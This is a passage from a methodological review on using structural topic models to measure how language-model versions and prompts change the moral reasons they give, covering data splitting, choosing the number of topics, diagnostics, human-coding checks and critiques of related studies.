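The researchers followed this rule in their own work. In an online experiment with 1,000 people, they described a man convicted of entering the United States illegally and varied whether he had a criminal record. Respondents said whether he should go to prison and explained why. The researchers labelled the topics using three categories chosen beforehand (prison, deportation and permission to stay). When they applied the model to the test set, they found that some labels were wrong. Relabelling the topics then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran a new experiment with another 1,000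 people, in which two members of the team labelled the topics independently. The new test set showed the same broad pattern as the earlier experiments. Respondents who read about a criminal record wrote more about severe punishment and deportation.

The main drawback of splitting is that each half is small. Egami and colleagues fitted 20 topics to repeated samples from about 13,000 political blog posts. The average shares of two prominent topics were reasonably stable with samples of 5,000 posts but less so with 1,000. Some of the instability at 1,000 remained even when they started the algorithm from the solution for the whole collection. Each half of the invented study has 600 justifications, which are shorter than blog posts but less varied in subject, so it's hard to say how stable their topic shares would be.

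The researcher should also split the answers by dilemma, so that she doesn't test topics tuned to the accountant's case on more answers about the accountant. But the function that prepares new documents for the fitted model drops every word that did not occur in the training set, so if *autonomy* appears only in a test dilemma, it is removed before the test begins. Placing every setting and every kind of moral conflict in both halves would reduce this loss.

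The researcher could use all the data for both training and testing by swapping the halves and repeating the analysis. Egami and colleagues advise against this because the two halves may produce different topics, leaving no single effect to average, and because she would begin the second round knowing what she saw in the first.

New answers are easier to collect from language models than from survey respondents, so the researcher can use all 1,200 justifications as the training set, settle on her topics, and then write new dilemmas and put them to both versions. If the true difference is 0.04 and varies between dilemmas as much as before, she would need about 110 new dilemmas for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent level.

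This works only while both versions are available. If the provider has withdrawn the older one, splitting the existing dilemmas would leave 20 for the test and a standard error of 0.034, almost as large as the difference. She would do better to analyse all 40 and call the result exploratory. Egami and colleagues think a study without a split can still be valid, but that its findings are less likely to replicate.

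## How many topics should there be, and do they measure moral considerations?

The rise of 4 percentage points in the duties topic comes from an STM with 20 topics, a number that the researcher chose. Suppose she refits the model with 30 topics and the duties topic splits in two:

| Model | Topic | Older version | Newer version | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 20 | Duties | 25% | 29% | +4 |
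| K = 30 | Rules and promises | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| K = 30 | Respect | 10% | 14% | +4 |

The text hasn't changed, and the two new topics add up to the old one. But "rules and promises" keeps most of the old topic's top words, so the researcher could easily mistake it for the old duties topic and report that the version effect has disappeared.

Splitting a topic can also make an effect harder to detect when both parts share it. If each part had gained 2 points, the effect on each would be half as large, but if the parts vary independently, its standard error would shrink by only about 30 per cent, so the t statistic based on dilemmas would fall from 1.7 to 1.2. Merging topics can hide an effect too. If rules fell by 5 points and respect rose by 5, a model with a single duties topic would show no change.

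Splits like this occur in real data. In the American election survey, the human coders used one category for terrorism, but the 60-topic STM that Roberts and colleagues fitted put *terror* and *terrorist* in different topics. The "terror" topic therefore missed a fifth of the answers in the coders' category, mostly answers with the word *terrorist*.

### Four diagnostics for K

The *stm* package's `searchK` function fits the model for each K on a list and calculates several scores. The researcher should run it only on her training documents.

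Held-out likelihood measures how well a model predicts words it was not fitted to. The package removes half the words from some documents (a tenth of the documents in one example), fits the model to the rest, and uses each document's estimated topic shares to predict the missing words. The score is the average log probability the model gives those words. In a benchmark that Roberts and colleagues ran on 5,000 blog posts with 100 topics, the STM without covariates scored −6.81, a typical probability of about 1 in 900 per word. An older program for the correlated topic model scored −7.11, or about 1 in 1,200.

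In moral justifications, many of the missing words will come from the dilemmas themselves, such as *accountant* and *expenses*. The score may therefore keep improving until K is near 40, when every dilemma could have its own topic. Those topics would reveal little about the reasons in the justifications.

Residual dispersion compares how much the word counts vary around the model's predictions with how much they would vary if the model were correct. According to R Documentation's *Residual dispersion test for topic number*, the ratio is 1 for a correct model, and a higher value suggests that K is too low. The same page calls this a very rough measure and warns that it can be very demanding for long documents. It may be demanding for justifications too, because a text that uses *dignity* once is more likely to use it again than the STM assumes. Adding topics won't necessarily remove this extra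 variation.

Semantic coherence, the score for how often a topic's top words occur together, has this formula for the top M words of topic *k*:

C_k = Σ_{i=2}^{M} Σ_{j=1}^{i−1} log[(D(v_i, v_j) + 1) / D(v_j)]

D(v_j) is the number of documents that contain word v_j, and D(v_i, v_j) is the number that contain both words. The 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero when two words never occur together. Suppose the top three words of the duties topic are *duty*, *promise* and *honest*. *Duty* occurs in 300 documents, 80 of which also contain *promise* and 90 *honest*. *Promise* occurs in 100, of which 40 contain *honest*. The coherence is:

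log(81/300) + log(91/300) + log(41/100) = −3.39

Scores nearer zero are better, but a topic whose top words were *should*, *person* and *right* could easily score better than this one. If each word occurred in 1,100 of the 1,200 documents and each pair in 1,000, the topic would score −0.28. Roberts and colleagues therefore also want topics to be exclusive, meaning that they share few top words.

To measure exclusivity, the package uses a score called FREX, for frequency and exclusivity:

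FREX_kv = [ω / ECDF(β_kv / Σ_j β_jv) + (1 − ω) / ECDF(β_kv)]⁻¹

The fraction β_kv / Σ_j β_jv is the word's probability in this topic divided by the sum of its probabilities in all topics. It is near 1 if the word hardly occurs in the others. ECDF converts a value into a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the proportion of words that score no higher. The weight ω is 0.7 in the package, which favours exclusivity. Some invented ranks show how the formula works:

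| Word in the duties topic | Exclusivity rank | Frequency rank | FREX |
|---|---|---|---|
| *should* | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| *promise* | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| *covenant* | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

FREX is a weighted harmonic mean, so a low rank on either measure lowers the score sharply. The score also depends on the weight ω. With ω at 0.5, the default in the survey paper's appendix, *covenant* would score 0.33.

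Coherence and exclusivity trade off against each other. Roberts and colleagues describe the extreme cases in the appendix. If every topic has the same common top words, coherence is very high and exclusivity very low. If the top words of each topic appear in no other topic and never occur together in real documents, the reverse is true. Moral vocabulary makes the trade-off worse, because a good topic about duties may include *harm* and so lose exclusivity.

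### Why there is no true K

Suppose `searchK` gives these results:

| K | Held-out likelihood | Coherence | Exclusivity | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.20 | −60 | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| 20 | −6.12 | −72 | 9.3 | 1.6 |
| 30 | −6.10 | −85 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 | −6.11 | −95 | 9.6 | 1.4 |

Coherence is best with 10 topics, prediction with 30, and exclusivity and dispersion with 40. Roberts and colleagues discard any fit that another fit beats on both coherence and exclusivity, but that rule would discard none of the fits here.

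Even with more data, there would be no correct number of topics for a diagnostic to find, because the language models didn't write their justifications by drawing words from a fixed number of topics. The package can choose the number itself if the user enters `K = 0`, but Roberts and colleagues warn that a different random seed can give a different number, and that users shouldn't treat the result as an estimate of the "true" one.

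The number of topics, K, sets the level of detail. Roberts and colleagues used 3 topics for the answers about immigration and 60 for the election survey, where people named many different national problems. The researcher should likewise choose K to suit her question. If she wants to compare duties with consequences, a model that puts promises and honesty in separate topics is more detailed than she needs, but one that merges duties with consequences is useless. Diagnostics can rule out poor models, and she can then read the topics in the two or three that remain.

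### Does the effect survive a different model?

Any single choice of K is open to challenge, so the researcher should show how much the result depends on it:

1. Fit the STM with 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 topics, keeping the text and the formula the same.
2. With the chosen K of 20, fit it again from 20 different starting values. These fits need a starting method other than spectral initialisation, such as a short run of LDA.
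3. Match the topics in each fit to those in the main model.
4. Where several topics match duties, add their shares in each document before estimating the version effect.
5. Report the effect from every fit, including any fit without a duties topic.

The package's `selectModel` function automates the fits in step 2, but by default it runs each model briefly and completes only the 20% with the highest likelihood. This is a sensible way to find a good model, but it may overstate stability, because the discarded runs might have given different effects.

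Step 3 is straightforward when the fits have the same number of topics. R Documentation's *Analyze Stability of Local STM Mode* describes two ways `multiSTM` can match a model's topics to those of a reference model. Global matching pairs each topic with a different reference topic, while local matching assigns each topic to the closest reference topic, even if another topic is already matched to it. The function then counts how many of the ten most probable words and ten most typical documents each pair shares. `multiSTM` works only for models without a content covariate.

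For different values of K, the researcher has to write the matching herself. Local matching suits this better because it can assign both "rules and promises" and "respect" to duties. It will also assign topics that resemble nothing in the main model, so someone who hasn't seen the version effects should check the matches. The results might be:

| K | Topics matched to duties | Change in the largest | Change in the sum |
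|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None (merged with consequences) | – | – |
| 15 | 1 | +3 | +3 |
| 20 | 1 | +4 | +4 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | +4 |
| 40 | 3 | +1 | +2 |

She can then report a rise of 2 to 4 points in four of the five models, and no separate duties topic in the fifth. The third column shows what would have happened without step 4.

This range is not a confidence interval, because all five models use the same justifications of the same 40 dilemmas. For a claim about dilemmas in general, the interval of −1 to 9 points from the previous section still applies. But if the effect had been positive in some models and negative in others, she could not have claimed even that these justifications contain more about duty.

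### Do good scores mean good topics?

A topic can appear every time the model is fitted and still not measure a moral consideration. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken? (2022)* therefore tests topic models on how stable their estimates are and how well their categories match the ones people find in the same texts.

*PROXANN* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people can use a topic as a category. A participant reads 15 keywords and seven documents from one topic and writes a label for it. The participant then rates seven more documents from 1 ("No, it doesn't fit") to 5 ("Yes, it fits") and ranks them by how well they represent the category. The topic's share of these documents varies from high to low, and one document has almost none of it. If the topic is a good measure, documents with a higher share should receive higher ratings.

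The researchers applied this test to 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US congressional bills. They compared LDA with a neural topic model and with BERTopic, which groups documents by the similarity of their numerical representations. Each model had 50 topics. The researchers tested eight of these per collection, with at least four recruits per topic. LDA, the oldest of the three models, did at least as well as the others.

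They then ranked the topics by how closely the models' shares agreed with people's ratings and rankings, and compared this ranking with one based on normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), the standard automated measure of coherence. NPMI is high when a topic's top words occur together more often than chance would predict. The correlations with people's judgments ranged from −0.18 to 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

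People did not agree closely either. Correlations between one participant's ratings and the average of the others' ranged from 0.09 for fit ratings of the bills to 0.41 for fit ratings of the Wikipedia articles. With only 24 topics per collection, the NPMI figures are also uncertain (standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14), so a weak positive relationship remains possible. The study did not test the STM or the package's own coherence score, which is closely related to NPMI but uses a different formula.

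Roberts and colleagues cite earlier work by Mimno and others, which found that this score did correlate well with human judgments of topic quality. The two findings may be compatible, since a topic can have a sensible word list and still receive high shares in the wrong documents. The shares matter more for moral justifications, because the version effect is a difference in shares.

Hoyle and colleagues also gave the tasks to language models. The best models judged individual documents about as well as a randomly chosen participant, but they were less reliable at ranking topics. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, reached correlations of 0.36 and 0.48 on Wikipedia but 0.21 and 0.22 on the bills. Newer models may do better.

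A more lasting limitation is that the proxy replaces only one person, while disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a poor topic. In this study, such disagreement usually meant that the topic was too broad or covered several themes. When the documents come from language models, the proxy might also judge justifications in its own style differently from others. A researcher who uses a proxy should choose a model from another developer and compare its judgments with people's on some of the topics.

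### Labelling without knowing the version

The easiest way to label a topic is to read its top ten words. *Words Alone*, an article in the Journal of Digital Humanities, criticises this habit and warns against assuming that a topic is stable across different sorts of documents. In models' moral justifications, a topic with *right*, *respect* and *person* at the top could be about moral rights, the right thing to do, or tactful conversation. It might also be about rights in one version's text and tact in the other's.

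The package's `labelTopics` function prints a topic's most probable words and the words with the highest FREX scores, among other lists, and `findThoughts` prints the documents with the highest share of the topic. Roberts and colleagues advise using both words and documents. But if the newer version's justifications tend to stick to one topic, the 20 documents with the highest share of a duties topic may all come from that version, and the researcher would label the topic without reading any of the older version's justifications.

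To check whether a topic measures the same thing in two versions, a researcher should take the ten documents from each version with the highest share of that topic, using no more than one per dilemma, and add a few with middling and very low shares. She then removes the version names and shuffles the documents. Two readers who haven't seen the estimated effects write a label for each topic. If they need one label for half the documents and another for the rest, and the halves match the versions, the topic doesn't measure the same thing in both.

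Some topics will not fit a moral label. In Roberts and colleagues' model of political blogs, the most common topic consisted of words that bloggers use all the time and was hard to interpret. The STM may also split what human readers would treat as one consideration, because its topics reflect differences between documents. If nearly every justification mentions harm, the model may produce separate topics for financial harm and harm to relationships, but none for harm in general.

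### Checking the topics against human codes

A stronger test is to have people code some of the justifications without seeing the topic shares. Roberts and colleagues provide a precedent in their comparison of hand coding with the STM for the immigration experiment. Encouraging people to worry raised the proportion of fearful or angry answers by 35 points for one coder and 26 for the other, and raised the topic about crime, jobs and welfare by 28. The two methods agree on the direction of the effect, but their figures measure different things because the coders counted whole answers and the STM estimated shares of text.

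The coders disagreed much more about the overall level. One judged 56 per cent of all answers fearful or angry, and the other judged 79 per cent. A study of moral justifications should therefore have at least two coders, and its claims about how often a reason appears will probably be less reliable than its claims about which version gives it more often.

The topic also matched the codes for individual answers, at least when the coders agreed with each other. Almost all the answers in which the topic's share was above 80 per cent were coded as fearful or angry, and none of those in which it was below 10 per cent were. Leaving out answers on which the coders disagreed probably made the match look better than it was. The topic did not measure fear itself. One answer about border control and immediate deportation had a low share of the topic, although the coders had judged it very fearful. It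 expressed the same emotion without the vocabulary of crime and welfare.

For the invented study, the researcher could randomly draw one justification per dilemma from each combination of version and prompt family. That gives 40 × 6 = 240 documents, 120 from each version. Two coders who don't know the version record whether each justification appeals to consequences, duties or care, using more than one code if needed. (A later section covers more detailed lists from philosophy and psychology.) The coders should also record which reason decides the case, since topic shares can't show this.

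She first checks how well the coders agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the study by Hoyle and colleagues, people rated how well documents fit LDA topics, and their agreement reached 0.71 on Wikipedia but only 0.31 on the bills. Agreement reached 0.80 for groups of documents based on Wikipedia's own categories, so the low figures probably reflect poor topics more than an unclear task. If trained coders can't agree on what counts as an appeal to care, the researcher should improve her definitions before blaming the STM.

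After settling their disagreements, she compares the codes with the topic shares separately for each version. An overall correlation is not enough, as these invented figures show:

| Average share of the duties topic | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications coded as appealing to duty (half of each version's) | 40% | 40% |
| Justifications not coded as appealing to duty | 10% | 18% |
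| All justifications | 25% | 29% |

The topic is related to the codes in both versions, and the averages reproduce the 4-point rise. But the coders found appeals to duty equally often in both versions, and the whole rise comes from justifications in which they found no such appeal. Perhaps the newer version uses *respect* and *owe* in passing, without giving a duty as a reason, in which case the version effect would be a measurement error.

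A difference in the first row would be harder to interpret. Justifications that appeal to duty can discuss it briefly or at length, so a higher share for the newer version might mean that it really does devote more of its text to duty. The coders could settle this by marking which sentences are about duty.

The researcher can test the second row by comparing shares between versions among the justifications without a duty code. With 60 such justifications from each version and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15 × √(2/60) = 2.7 points. She would probably notice a bias of 8 points but could easily miss one of 4. A sample of 240 can therefore reveal a seriously biased topic, but it can't rule out an error as large as the effect she wants to report. Halving the standard error would take four times as many coded justifications, or 960 of the 1,200.

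## What have studies using the model on comparable text found?

No published study appears to have fitted an STM with version or prompt covariates to language models' moral justifications. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues examine the moral explanations of six language models, but they assess them with Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care and fairness.

The closest STM studies each cover only part of a comparison of language models' moral justifications across versions and prompts. McGee and colleagues fitted an STM to language models' explanations of their exam answers. Stephen France and Pia Albinsson varied both the language model and the prompt in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, but their subject was tourism. Togashi, Watahiki and colleagues (2026) analysed Japanese students' written reasons for a moral choice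 in *Diversity of Ethical Decision-Making Frames and Departmental Differences*.

| Study | Text | Fitted to | Prevalence covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee and colleagues | 15 language models' explanations of statistics answers | 1,350 documents together | Language model, exam, question type, image |
| France and Albinsson | Words that students and a language model associate with five cities | Students and language model separately | City |
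| Togashi and colleagues | 203 students' responses to one dilemma | 400 documents together | Department, role, year of study, religion, decision about reporting |

### Do topic shares differ between language models?

The exam study used 90 questions from four statistics exams, ranging from high school to doctoral level. Fifteen language models each answered every question once and explained their answers. The models came from four developers and included several versions from each, such as Claude 3.7, 4 and 4.6, so the study also compared versions.

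The models' topic shares looked very similar, although their scores on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 55 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.3. McGee and colleagues conclude that the models refer to much the same statistical concepts and differ more in how reliably they apply them.

But the questions could have produced this similarity. Many of the 20 topics are exam subjects, such as histograms, boxplots and confidence intervals, and all 15 models answered the same questions. An explanation of a boxplot will probably mention medians and quartiles whether or not it is correct. If the topics mainly reflect the subjects of the questions, every model will have nearly the same average topic shares, however differently the models reason.

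McGee and colleagues argue that the topics are general patterns of reasoning, because 18 of the 20 are prominent in more than one question and, by their count, eight appear in three or four exams (their table lists only five). But a topic can also recur because the exams cover the same material. The boxplot topic is prominent in 12 questions across all four exams, which may just mean that all four ask about boxplots.

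A topic that McGee and colleagues call "Reasoning with Incomplete Information" offers a better test, because it describes a way of responding. Some questions depended on an image that a model couldn't interpret or on an earlier result that it hadn't received. GPT-5 declined to reach a conclusion on 19 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, while Grok 4.3 always gave an answer. McGee and colleagues added the outcome of each response (correct, incorrect, no conclusion or blank) as a covariate and found no evidence that it affected topic prevalence, although we would expect responses without a conclusion to contain more of this topic. The topic may follow the questions that lack information rather than the responses that acknowledge the gap. There may also have been too few responses without a conclusion (roughly 80 of 1,095) to show a difference.

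Averaging over all the questions also makes real differences look smaller. The hypothesis-testing topic is prominent in 12 of the 90 questions. If it took up 60 per cent of one model's explanations of those questions and 50 per cent of another's, and 2 per cent of both models' other explanations, the overall averages would be 9.7 and 8.4 per cent. The 10-point difference on the 12 questions would shrink to 1.3 points overall. The same would happen with a moral reason that applies to only a few dilemmas.

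McGee and colleagues present the comparison as a heatmap, a grid whose colours show each model's average share of each topic. They say they estimated effects with the *stm* package's regression function, but they report no estimates or intervals for the differences between models. "Similar" therefore means that the rows look alike. A reader could easily miss a change of 4 points, like the one in the invented study's duties topic.

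Blank responses also make it uncertain how many documents the STM used. Gemini 2.0 left 15 of the 73 multiple-choice questions blank and GPT-5 left three, but the stated total of 1,350 documents includes every model's response to every question. An STM can't use a document without words. Unless the blank responses contained an explanation but no answer, the STM used fewer documents than stated, and Gemini 2.0's averages cover a different set of questions from the other models'.

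Even so, fitting one topic model to all the text was a clear improvement on an earlier study. In *Generative AI Takes a Statistics Exam*, McGee and Sadler (2025) fitted a separate three-topic LDA model to the answers from each of three ChatGPT versions, with only 16 answers per version. GPT-3.5's first topic began with *heart*, *cholesterol* and *disease*, while the first topics of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini concerned descriptive statistics. The medical topic came from one question, where GPT-3.5 couldn't read a table and wrote about published evidence linking cholesterol to heart disease instead of running the requested test. The models did behave differently on that question, but the samples were so small that a single answer shaped a whole topic.

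McGee and Sadler judged GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini the most alike in their topics, but in their abstract they pair GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o-mini on the text measures as a whole. The topics also changed slightly each time they reran the algorithm. Work on language models still commonly fits a separate topic model to each group of texts. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), for example, ran BERTopic separately for four model families and three size groups, then compared the ten most representative topics from each run.

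### Do the models use different words?

After finding similar topics, McGee and colleagues asked whether the models expressed them in similar language. They measured this outside the STM, using TF–IDF cosine similarity. This method weights a word more heavily if it is frequent in a text but rare in the collection, then compares two texts' weights on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical weights). The 15 models form 105 pairs for each question, which gives 9,450 comparisons over the 90 questions.

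Pairs of models from the same developer had an average similarity of 0.510, against 0.481 for pairs from different developers. The difference was 0.029 (95 per cent interval 0.021 to 0.037). McGee and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole questions, but it treats the 15 models as fixed, so it doesn't show whether other models from these developers would follow the pattern. The results for individual developers vary a lot:

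| Developer | Models | Similarity among its own models | Average similarity to other developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 0.614 | 0.512 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.511 | 0.474 |
| Google | 3 | 0.491 | 0.478 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.414 | 0.462 |

(The last column combines their separate figures for each pair of developers.) xAI's three models resembled one another less than they resembled the other developers' models. OpenAI's models make up 15 of the 24 same-developer pairs, so the overall average depends heavily on them.

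The figures in the third column are the most relevant to comparing versions, and by that measure Anthropic's explanations appear to have changed less between versions than xAI's did. But the study has no baseline for how much two answers from the same version to the same question would differ, because McGee and colleagues collected only one answer per question. The similarity of 0.614 between versions would mean almost no change if repeated answers from Claude 4 had an average similarity of 0.62, but a substantial change if they averaged 0.85.

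A low cosine similarity also doesn't show whether two explanations use different words for the same concept or discuss different concepts. A content covariate would have let the researchers look for differences in wording within each topic, but with about 90 short texts per model, they could probably have detected only large ones.

In a tourism study, France and Albinsson asked 173 American students for up to four words or short phrases they associated with each of five US cities (Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Nashville, New Orleans and New York). They gave language models a similar task, then fitted a nine-topic STM to the students' answers and another to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. After reading the top words for each STM's topics, they judged that the two sets closely matched, with some differences in emphasis. For instance, casinos were prominent in several of the students' topics, but Gemini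 mentioned them too rarely to produce a casino topic.

Gemini's topics contained words such as *jazzsoaked*, *walletemptying* and *gumboscented*. France and Albinsson suggest that much of the responses' apparent diversity came from compounds like these rather than from a wider range of themes. Text preparation probably exaggerated that diversity further. The vocabulary also includes *overthetop*, which suggests that the software deleted hyphens and joined the words on either side. A topic model treats *jazzsoaked* as unrelated to *jazz*, which was a top word in one of the students' topics.

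The same step would distort the text of moral justifications. If one version writes *harm-minimising* and *rule-based* where another writes *minimise harm* and *follow the rule*, deleting the hyphens hides the shared words *harm* and *rule*. A content covariate can't fix this, because most of the joined words are too rare for the STM to estimate a difference. Replacing each hyphen with a space would preserve the shared words.

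### Do the topics capture moral reasons?

Togashi and colleagues studied the text closest to moral justifications. They asked students at three universities to respond to a dilemma in which a company's accountant discovers that a colleague has been taking company funds. The colleague is a childhood friend, and their children attend the same school. The missing money roughly equals the company's reported deficit, the shareholders' meeting is approaching, and nobody else has noticed. The students explained what they would do and why, once as the accountant and once as a board member. The 203 students produced 400 usable documents.

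Togashi and colleagues tried models with 3 to 20 topics and chose one with 13. Business students devoted more of their text to four topics: moral considerations and interpersonal conflict, concealment to protect the company's image, the risk of complicity, and disclosure that limits damage to the organisation. Engineering students devoted more to three: accounting responsibility and professional ethics, directors' responsibility and crisis response, and disclosure to maintain trust. The researchers plot these differences with 95 per cent intervals but don't state the size of the differences in the text.

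Unlike the exam topics, most of these topics describe considerations that might count for or against an action. The shared dilemma is probably an important reason. Because everyone responded to the same case, words about hospitals or trolleys could not form a separate topic, and the differences in wording came from what the students chose to discuss. This suggests that an STM can find moral considerations when the subject stays fixed, though a different dilemma might have produced different considerations or a different gap between departments.

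Some topics still mix the reason with the choice, such as "Concealment to protect the company's image." The STM included the student's decision about reporting as a covariate, but Togashi and colleagues acknowledge that this decision may depend on the considerations in the text. A study of language models would face the same problem if it used the model's verdict as a covariate. Holding the verdict fixed shows whether two versions give different reasons for the same choice, but it can hide a change in reasons that accompanies a change in verdicts, so researchers should report results with and without the verdict as a covariate.

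The text preparation may have further obscured the choice between reporting and not reporting. The researchers kept nouns, verbs and adjectives but removed auxiliaries. Japanese usually negates a verb with an auxiliary, so "report" and "not report" may have become the same word. They also set the package to drop words that appeared in ten or fewer documents, which would have removed any distinctive term that only a few students used.

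The differences between departments could partly reflect differences between universities, because the business students attended a private university in Tokyo while the engineering students attended two national universities in other regions. The researchers acknowledge this and make no causal claim.

### Does the prompt change the reasons?

Asking the students to answer as an accountant or as a board member was like changing a model's prompt. Togashi and colleagues found only small differences between the two roles, and the interval for the difference included zero for every topic. They suggest that the students may lack the work experience to imagine the roles in detail, or that the roles may affect word choice more than topic prevalence.

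They also mention that each student answered twice, so the documents are not independent. This matters more than it may seem, because it affects their two comparisons in opposite ways. Suppose a student's two answers have a correlation of 0.5 in their share of a topic:

| Comparison | How the two answers enter | Error from treating them as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Business and engineering | Both answers are in the same group | Standard error about 18% too small |
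| Accountant and board member | One answer is in each group | Standard error about 41% too large |

Two similar answers from one business student provide less information about business students than answers from two people would. But the similarity helps when comparing roles, because the student's usual preoccupations appear in both answers and cancel out. Ignoring the pairing therefore makes the department differences look more certain and the role differences less certain, which matches the pattern the researchers reported. The role may still have had little or no effect, since the estimated differences were also small, but an analysis that accounted for the pairing would have been a stronger test of it with the same data.

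The topics labelled as accounting responsibility and directors' responsibility were not clearly more common in the matching roles, although both were more common among engineering students. This may be because the dilemma mentions the accounts and the board, so students in either role could have discussed both. The labels may also be misleading. ChatGPT suggested candidate labels from each topic's top words and six typical documents, and the researchers chose the final ones, but they don't report checking the topics against human codes.

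France and Albinsson varied prompts much more. They used five: the first was basic, and the second was longer and asked for creativity. The third added an instruction to sample from the full range of possible responses, and the last two also included 10 or 50 of the students' answers as examples. They gave these prompts to six language models at five temperatures, for three tasks and five cities. This made 2,250 combinations with about 173 responses each, or roughly 390,000 responses.

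Prompt and model had large effects on the form of the responses. In a regression that held the other conditions fixed, responses to the longer prompt were about 18 words longer than responses to the basic one, and GPT-5.1's responses were about 27 words longer than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The regression had no interaction terms, so it doesn't show whether the longer prompt affected some models more than others. In initial tests, the researchers found little difference between putting all the instructions in one message and dividing them between the system prompt and the user's message. This is weak evidence that the placement of an instruction matters little, but it doesn't show the effect of changing the instruction itself.

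The STM's only covariate was city, and the researchers fitted it to language-model text from one combination of model, prompt and temperature, which they chose because its word diversity was closest to the students'. They also chose nine topics for Gemini partly to match the nine from the students. The study therefore shows that one carefully selected setting can produce themes broadly similar to those in people's answers, but it doesn't measure whether a different prompt changes those themes.

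### What would each design need?

The exam study is the easiest to adapt, because McGee and colleagues already fitted one STM to text from several versions with the language model as a covariate. They would need to replace the exam questions with dilemmas that place each moral conflict in several settings, use more than one prompt family, and collect several answers to each prompt. With their 15 models, 40 dilemmas, three prompt families and five answers each, this would give 9,000 documents for a single system prompt. They could then estimate the version difference within each dilemma, with an interval, instead of relying on a heatmap. However, xAI has already retired two of the three Grok models in the study, so nobody can test them with a new prompt.

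France and Albinsson could answer a version-and-prompt question about tourism without collecting more text. At one temperature, their word-association task provides about 5 × 6 × 5 × 173 = 25,950 responses. They could fit one STM to all of them with the formula `~ model * prompt + city`, then compare the prompts' effects on topic shares between models. To study moral justifications, they would have to replace the cities with dilemmas and ask for a choice and an explanation instead of four short phrases. They should also drop the prompts that contain people's answers, because a language model may copy words from those examples, and the copied words would appear in the STM as an effect of the prompt on the model's own reasons.

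To adapt the design by Togashi and colleagues, a researcher would replace the students with language models and use many more dilemmas. Each version would answer every dilemma several times in each role, such as accountant or board member. She would then compare the roles within each dilemma and version, using the pairing that the original analysis ignored. Adding dilemmas would bring back the problem of topics that follow the subject. To limit it, she could first collect several hundred answers to a single dilemma and fit an STM to those alone. She could then look for the considerations it reveals when labeling the topics from the full collection, although she would have to expect other dilemmas to raise new ones.

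## What have other methods found about version and prompt effects on moral justifications?

Researchers who study language models' moral justifications directly have usually started from a taxonomy of possible reasons and recorded which ones each text contains. An STM does not need a taxonomy, so it can provide a partly independent check on their findings. For example, if coders find that a certain prompt produces more reasons about consequences, a topic about consequences should also make up a larger share of the text under that prompt.

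### Reasons before and after the choice

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, asked 85 language models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Their 640 dilemmas varied the size of two groups of people and the members' age, gender, fitness and social status. The models had to give their reasoning before their choice under one prompt and after it under another.

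After reading roughly 100 responses, the researchers listed 16 reasons. Eight are consequentialist, or about outcomes, such as saving the most lives or saving the people with the longest to live. The other eight are deontological, or about duties, rights or equal treatment, such as protecting the vulnerable. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then assigned one or more of these reasons to each response.

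The researchers report the consequentialist share of reasons minus the deontological share. Converted into the consequentialist share alone (and ignoring responses that fit neither category), their averages are:

| How the groups differ | Reasoning before the choice | Reasoning after the choice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 68% | 79% | +11 |
| Fitness | 51% | 62% | +11 |
| Social status | 48% | 55% | +7 |
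| Gender | 43% | 50% | +7 |
| All dilemmas | 53% | 62% | +9 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that reasoning before the choice favours deontological principles. On these averages, it produces a larger share of deontological reasons than reasoning after the choice, but slightly more than half of the reasons are still consequentialist. The subject of the dilemma mattered more than the order. The consequentialist share differs by 25 points or more between the age and gender dilemmas, but by only 7 to 11 points between the two prompts. An STM study should find a similar pattern if it compares the two orders within each dilemma.

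The order may not be the only cause of the difference. The reasoning-first prompt labelled the reasoning "Scratchpad", but models kept writing the scratchpad first even when asked for the decision first, so the researchers used "Reasoning" in the choice-first prompt. They checked Gemini's coding by hand only on reasoning written before a choice, where it agreed well with two human coders (one coded 64 responses and the other eight). If Gemini was less accurate on explanations written after a choice, part of the 9-point difference could be coding error.

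When the groups differed in size, models also saved the larger one more often if they reasoned before choosing (about 79 per cent of the time) than if they chose first (64 per cent). They wrote less about consequences when they reasoned first, so this seems odd. Part of the explanation may be that the taxonomy counts "treat everyone as equals" as deontological, although someone who values every life equally has a reason to save five people instead of one. Models that gave this reason more often also tended to save the larger group more often.

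Other experiments confirm that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, replaced the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" in similar car dilemmas, which often reversed a model's preference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models everyday dilemmas from Reddit and varied whether the explanation or the verdict came first and whether the instructions were in the system prompt or the user's message. Verdicts under these structured prompts agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. Repeating an identical prompt changed 4 to 13 per cent of verdicts, so chance alone can't explain the disagreement. The sample had equal numbers of dilemmas for each type of verdict, which may have made it more contested than everyday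 dilemmas usually are.

Where instructions are placed may therefore matter more for moral verdicts than it did in France and Albinsson's tourism study, although the 67.6 per cent figure doesn't separate the effects of placement and order. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva coded the explanations only for confident words such as *clearly* and tentative ones such as *perhaps*, so their study doesn't show whether the moral reasons changed along with the verdicts.

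### Why did another study find no prompt effect?

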